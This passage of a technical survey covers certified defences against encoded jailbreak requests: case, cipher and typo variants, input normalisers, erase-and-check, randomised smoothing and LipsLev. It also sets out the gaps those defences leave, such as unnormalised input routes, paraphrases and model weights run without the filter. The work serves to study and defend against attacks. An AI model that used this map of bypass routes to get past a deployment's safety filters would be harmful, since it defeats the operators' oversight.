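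Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safety training. These small changes in wording often shifted the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, in one case from about 5 × 10^-12 to 0.0015. The smallest estimates are uncertain because 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm them, but differences this large are a reason not to assume that a result for one encoding holds for the rest of its family.

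They then used these estimates to predict the worst case among new requests. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose probability of harm is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is

$$1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

Estimates from 30 per cent of the rewritten requests worked well as predictions of the worst cases in the other 70 per cent. The formula assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones, as they did in this experiment.

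Importance sampling makes rare responses to a given prompt more frequent. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, look for rare prompts instead. Their program RARETRAP estimates how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses. It starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the tenth with the most extreme responses. By making small random changes to these, it generates a new set that is at least as extreme, and repeats the process until it reaches the target. The probability is then a product of larger ones. For one model, three rounds of selection and a last set in which 41 per cent of prompts reached the target gave

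$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.41 = 0.00041.$$

This took 3,700 responses. The same number of independent draws would have contained only one or two such cases on average.

In four comparisons, the average estimates fell within the Clopper–Pearson intervals from direct sampling. Eshra and colleagues do not claim that their estimates are accurate for much smaller probabilities. They also found that using a different model to define the distribution of random prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. A decision diagram avoids this ambiguity because there is only one uniform distribution over the family.

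To use this method for refusal, a tester would need a score that shows how close a model is to complying, such as the probability that its response begins with a refusal. If a test only returns pass or fail, the program can't rank the strings that pass. Even with a good score, the result is an estimate rather than a bound. If one string in a million fails and the model refuses all similar strings with full confidence, the scores don't help locate the failure, and the program is unlikely to find it sooner than uniform sampling would.

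## Normalising inputs so that fewer cases need checking

Bounding a transformer's response to a million encodings is hard, but a developer can change the system so that the model never receives most of them. A normaliser $N$ is a fixed program in front of the model that rewrites every input into a standard form. The response to an encoding $x$ is then $M(N(x))$, and

$$\forall x \in D:\ R(M(N(x))) = 1 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \forall y \in N(D):\ R(M(y)) = 1.$$

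The image of the family, $N(D)$, is the set of different strings that the normaliser produces from it. If $N$ turns capitals into small letters, all 1,048,576 mixed-case forms of the running example become "reveal the secret codes". With greedy decoding and responses of 100 tokens, the check takes about 100 forward passes instead of 105 million.

This reduction works for any model and requires no bounds on its internal states, but it doesn't make the model refuse. If the model complies with the one remaining string, it complies with all 1,048,576.

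### Computing the image

If a transducer describes the normaliser, a program can compute the image by composing the family's diagram with it. The transducer for lower-casing has one state, where it reads each character and writes its lower-case form. Composition therefore keeps the 24 nodes of the mixed-case diagram and changes only the labels. The edges "r" and "R" from the root are now both labelled "r" and lead to the same node, so the program merges them. After it merges all such edges, only one path remains.

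The program must finish merging before it counts. The diagram for strings with at most two capitals has 66 nodes and 211 paths. After relabelling, all 211 paths spell the same string. Making the diagram deterministic reduces it to 24 nodes and one path, but in other cases this step can make a diagram exponentially larger.

The table shows the size of the image for several families. In the second row, each letter has a lowercase form, a capital and three lookalikes. Lower-casing leaves the lookalikes unchanged.

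| Encoding family | Strings | After lower-casing | After also replacing lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any letter in either case | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |
| Five forms for each letter | about 95 trillion | about 1.1 trillion | 1 |
| Shift cipher, either case | 27,262,976 | 26 | 26 |
| At most one typing error, either case | 2,001,731,584 | 1,247 | 1,247 |

The number of forward passes in an exhaustive check is roughly the size of the image times the response length. The last family would take about 200 billion forward passes without a normaliser and 124,700 with one. A tester can therefore compare normalisers before running the model.

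### Clusters of words and typos

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) uses this reduction to protect text classifiers against typing errors. Each word could have one letter inserted, deleted or replaced, or two neighbouring letters swapped, but its first and last characters had to stay the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 variants under this rule, and the film reviews in one of the paper's datasets average 10^97.

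Their normaliser sorts the 100,000 most frequent English words into clusters and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its cluster. It treats an unknown word as a misspelling of the most frequent word that could have produced it. If no word could have, it writes a placeholder. Because the normaliser handles each word separately, the size of the image is a product,

$$|N(D)| = \prod_i |B(w_i)|,$$

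where $B(w_i)$ is the set of outputs that the permitted forms of the $i$-th word can produce. If two words have two possible outputs each and the others have one, the image contains four strings. Running the classifier on all four gives its exact worst case.

The difficulty is choosing the clusters. "aut" could be a misspelling of "at" or "aunt", so if these words are in different clusters, the normaliser will sometimes choose the wrong one. Putting words that share a misspelling into one cluster avoids this, but it also groups some words that don't share one. For example, "at" and "about" share no misspelling, but each shares one with "abet", so all three end up in the same cluster and the classifier can't distinguish them.

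Jones and colleagues call the two competing goals stability and fidelity. Stability is high when a word's variants produce few different outputs, and fidelity is high when different words stay distinct. For a set of clusters $C$, they define

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,|B(w)|, \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = -\sum_w \rho(w)\,\lVert v_w - \mu_w \rVert^2.$$

Here $\rho(w)$ is the frequency of word $w$, $v_w$ is a vector with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere, and $\mu_w$ is the frequency-weighted average of these vectors over the word's cluster. Merging two single words with frequencies $a$ and $b$ lowers fidelity by $2ab/(a+b)$. If each makes up 1 per cent of the text, the loss is 0.01. If one of them is a hundred times rarer, the loss is only about 0.0002, so the method mostly loses detail about rare words. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and merges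 pairs of clusters as long as this improves the sum of 0.3 times fidelity and 0.7 times stability.

The table gives the average accuracy of the BERT classifier, in per cent, over six language tasks. The third column shows accuracy after a limited search for damaging errors, so the worst-case accuracy may be lower.

| System | Unchanged text | After the search | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
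| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | – |
| BERT, trained with random errors | 83.1 | 12.2 | – |
| Spelling corrector, then BERT | 78.2 | 35.3 | – |
| Clusters of all linked words, then BERT | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Balanced clusters, then BERT | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

With balanced clusters, all variants of a text became the same string for 46 per cent of test examples on average. Only 0.009 per cent of examples had variants that became more than 10,000 different strings, and Jones and colleagues counted those examples as failures. The spelling corrector also normalises text and preserves more of the original. But it sometimes chooses a wrong word, and finding out when would mean running it on every variant.

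A normaliser can achieve perfect stability for some families. Suppose a writer may rearrange the letters inside each word but must keep the first and last in place, which gives the running example 864 forms. A normaliser that puts the inner letters in alphabetical order maps them all to one string, but it also makes "codes" and "coeds" identical. Using clusters that have the same effect, Jones and colleagues measured an accuracy of 81.4 per cent on both unchanged text and the worst-case rearrangements. Without the clusters, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.2 per cent on unchanged text to 15.7 per cent when a search chose the rearrangements.

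### What normalisation destroys

A classifier can often do without details that a chatbot needs. Lower-casing removes the difference between "Polish" and "polish". In Python, "True" is a value but "true" is normally an undefined name, so a model that receives only lower-case code can't detect when someone has mistakenly written "true" for "True".

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes normalisation rules. The form called NFKC replaces wide or decorative versions of letters with ordinary ones, but it also turns "5²" into "52". It leaves Cyrillic letters unchanged even when they look exactly like Latin ones, so a service needs a separate table for lookalikes. Such a table would turn the Russian word "сор", which means litter, into the English "cop". Applying it only to words that mix alphabets would protect ordinary Russian, but fewer encodings would be reduced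 to the same text.

If a service accepts tokens directly, it can convert them to text and tokenise the text again. This reduces up to 4,194,304 tokenisations of the running example to one. Training on varied tokenisations only makes the model less sensitive to them. Retokenising keeps the text the same, but the model may receive its own earlier replies in different tokens from those it wrote, and the service can't reuse the prefix cache from the first difference onwards. The service also has to handle control markers separately, so that user text that looks like a marker doesn't become one.

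Decoding is riskier because the program has to guess which passages are encoded. Every four-letter English word is also valid Base64, and a user who asks about a Base64 file may need the model to receive it unchanged. The program must also decode before it converts the input to lower case, since changing the case of Base64 text usually corrupts the message.

For shift ciphers, a program could shift every text so that it begins with "a". All 26 encodings of the running example would become "anenju cqn bnlanc lxmnb". This normalisation is stable, but it would also make most ordinary questions unreadable.

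A service can avoid most of this damage by normalising only a copy of the input, which a guardrail classifier checks. If the classifier doesn't flag the copy, the model receives the original. For shift ciphers, the service can lower-case the copy, try all 26 shifts and block the prompt if the classifier flags any of the results. One of the 26 results is always the plain request, so if the classifier flags "reveal the secret codes", the service blocks all 27,262,976 combinations of shift and case. The service can reply with a fixed refusal, so the proof doesn't depend on a judge.

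Checking every version of a prompt takes up to 26 classifier runs and increases false alarms. If each version of a harmless text has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the service wrongly blocks about 2.6 per cent of harmless prompts.

### Certificates built into the classifier

#### Erasing added text

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to requests with extra text. Its method, erase-and-check, removes tokens from a prompt in every permitted way and runs a safety filter on each result. If someone has added up to $d$ tokens to a request, one of the results is the original request, so the method blocks the longer prompt whenever the filter flags the original.

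For text added at the end, $d = 20$ takes at most 21 filter runs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those runs cover about 10^94 possible additions. If the extra tokens can be anywhere, the method has to try erasing every subset of up to $d$ tokens. For a prompt of 20 tokens and $d = 6$, this takes 60,460 runs. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, erasing up to six tokens from anywhere took an average of 28 seconds per safe prompt, even with the small classifier DistilBERT as the filter.

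The certified detection rate equals the filter's accuracy on unmodified requests, which was 92 per cent for Llama 2 on 520 harmful prompts and 100 per cent for DistilBERT on 120. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method correctly labelled 97 per cent of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98 per cent using DistilBERT.

The guarantee covers added tokens but not changes to the request itself, so it doesn't cover "REVEAL the secret codes". It also assumes that the request's own tokens stay intact. If a user types "codesmith", a tokeniser might split it into "code" and "smith", and erasing whole tokens would never leave "codes". Erasing single characters would solve this but would take more filter runs.

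#### Random deletion and masking

Randomised smoothing replaces one classification with a vote. The program makes many copies of a text, deletes or masks random words in each, and takes the most common verdict. Suppose it deletes each word with probability $p$, and someone has replaced $r$ words. All the replaced words disappear from a copy with probability $p^r$, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The change can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes. With two possible verdicts, the majority stays the same if its share $p_A$ satisfies

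$$p_A - (1 - p^r) > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

This condition can hold for up to six replaced words if the program deletes 90 per cent of the words, but not for even one if it deletes 50 per cent. The method therefore works best for long texts that a classifier can still recognise from a few words.

*CERT-ED* (2024) uses a fixed deletion rate and also covers inserted and deleted words. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of longer texts. AdaptDel+, the version tuned for different text lengths, certified an average of 12.4 word edits on spam detection, compared with 5.0 for the fixed rate. Its accuracy was 96.9 per cent, compared with 98.0 per cent without smoothing. On restaurant and shop reviews with five possible ratings, accuracy fell from 69.3 to 56.2 per cent and the average certificate covered 0.8 edits. Each certificate takes 5,000 classifier runs, or about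 two seconds on one graphics card, and holds with 95 per cent confidence.

Counting edits in whole words works poorly for mixed-case text. "REVEAL THE SECRET CODES" differs from "reveal the secret codes" in all four words, so a certificate that covers both would also cover "recite the famous poems" and every other four-word text. Lower-casing the input before the vote avoids this problem.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply masking to the decision of a Llama 3 model to refuse or comply. Their test set-up reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 84.2 to 1.2 per cent, but the certificate itself has an error. If $P_0$ is the probability that a copy contains none of the changed tokens, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the two verdicts, they require

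$$p_A - p_B > 1 - 2P_0.$$

Each affected vote can move from one verdict to the other, so the right side should be $2(1 - P_0)$. Suppose a request has ten tokens, each copy keeps one, and the model refuses when the copy keeps any of six of them. Changing two of those six can turn the majority to compliance, but the published formula certifies the refusal against up to five changed tokens. The certificate also depends on estimates from random samples, although the paper calls it deterministic.

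SmoothLLM changes random characters and combines the responses. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), SmoothLLM's original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters have changed. The paper instead assumes that the attack then fails with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. This may suit attacks that depend on an exact string, but a request in mixed case can remain readable after several changes.

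A newer method certifies inputs with much less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses sample inputs to calibrate a fast check against a certificate that takes far more computation. On a set of photographs, this reduced the certification step from 1,950 model runs to one, while the certified share fell from 70 to 56 per cent. The guarantee limits wrong approvals to 5 per cent on average over inputs, so the check could still approve a wrong verdict for any particular request.

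#### LipsLev: a limit on the effect of each edit

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced a certificate that needs no sampling. Their method, LipsLev, calculates a number $G$ such that inserting, deleting or replacing one character changes the classifier's margin by at most $G$. The margin is the difference between the scores of the chosen label and another label. If it is $m$, the classifier keeps preferring the chosen label for up to

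$$\left\lfloor \frac{m}{G} \right\rfloor$$

edits. With $m = 2.7$ and $G = 1$, for example, two edits are safe. The certificate uses the smallest such number over all other labels.

LipsLev finds $G$ by multiplying the limits for the separate layers. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that this product is an upper bound, but *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes that it is usually far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite. Each layer can double a change, so the product is 4, although the two layers together leave every input as it was.

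Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its limit during training. This lowered accuracy on one set of film reviews from 87.2 to 66.6 per cent, but they could verify nothing without this or a similar constraint. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, their most accurate model classified 74.8 per cent of unchanged texts correctly. LipsLev verified 38.8 per cent of texts against one edit and 13.9 per cent against two. Running the model on every one-edit variant showed that the true share for one edit was 62.1 per cent, but this took 29 seconds per text instead of about 0.01.

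Their classifiers also treat capital letters as lowercase. One certificate for a single edit to the running example would therefore cover all 2,001,731,584 strings in the last row of the first table. It would also cover "repeal the secret codes", a different request that the classifier would have to label the same way.

The tested networks read single characters and have only one convolutional layer, which processes short stretches of text at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three main reasons why the method doesn't extend directly to transformers. It would need a similar limit for the tokeniser, which groups characters into tokens. Transformers that read single characters don't need a tokeniser, but they classify texts poorly. Standard attention also has no finite limit on how strongly it can amplify a change.

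#### Comparing the methods

The table compares what each method covers and costs. Its accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they don't rank the methods.

| Method | Changes covered | Runs per input in use | Effect on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced word clusters | one typing error in every word | 1 | accuracy falls from 86.2 to 76.1% |
| Erase-and-check, DistilBERT | up to 20 tokens added at the end | up to 21 | about 2% of safe prompts blocked |
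| AdaptDel+, spam detection | 12.4 word edits on average | 5,000 | accuracy falls from 98.0 to 96.9% |
| LipsLev, film reviews | a few character edits | 1 | accuracy falls from 87.2 to 66.6% |

### Where the guarantee applies

A proof that uses a normaliser covers the deployed system, not the model alone. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the normaliser, and the proof then covers only inputs already in standard form. The same problem arises within a service if text can reach the model without passing through the normaliser, such as from an uploaded file or a web search result. The developer has to normalise the text from every route or exclude the routes that aren't normalised from the claim.

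The transducer in the proof must also match the program that the service runs. Even lower-casing has exceptions, such as the Turkish capital "İ", which Unicode's standard rules turn into two characters, a small "i" and a separate dot. If a software update changes such a rule, the tester must recompute the image and run the model on any new strings.

Variants that the normaliser doesn't collapse remain separate cases. Lower-casing, for example, has no effect on a paraphrase such as "tell me the secret codes". A family that no transducer describes, such as compressed text, has no diagram from which to compute the image. More rules can cover more variants, but each rule may also give a harmless text the same standard form as a forbidden request, and the service would then have to treat both the same way.
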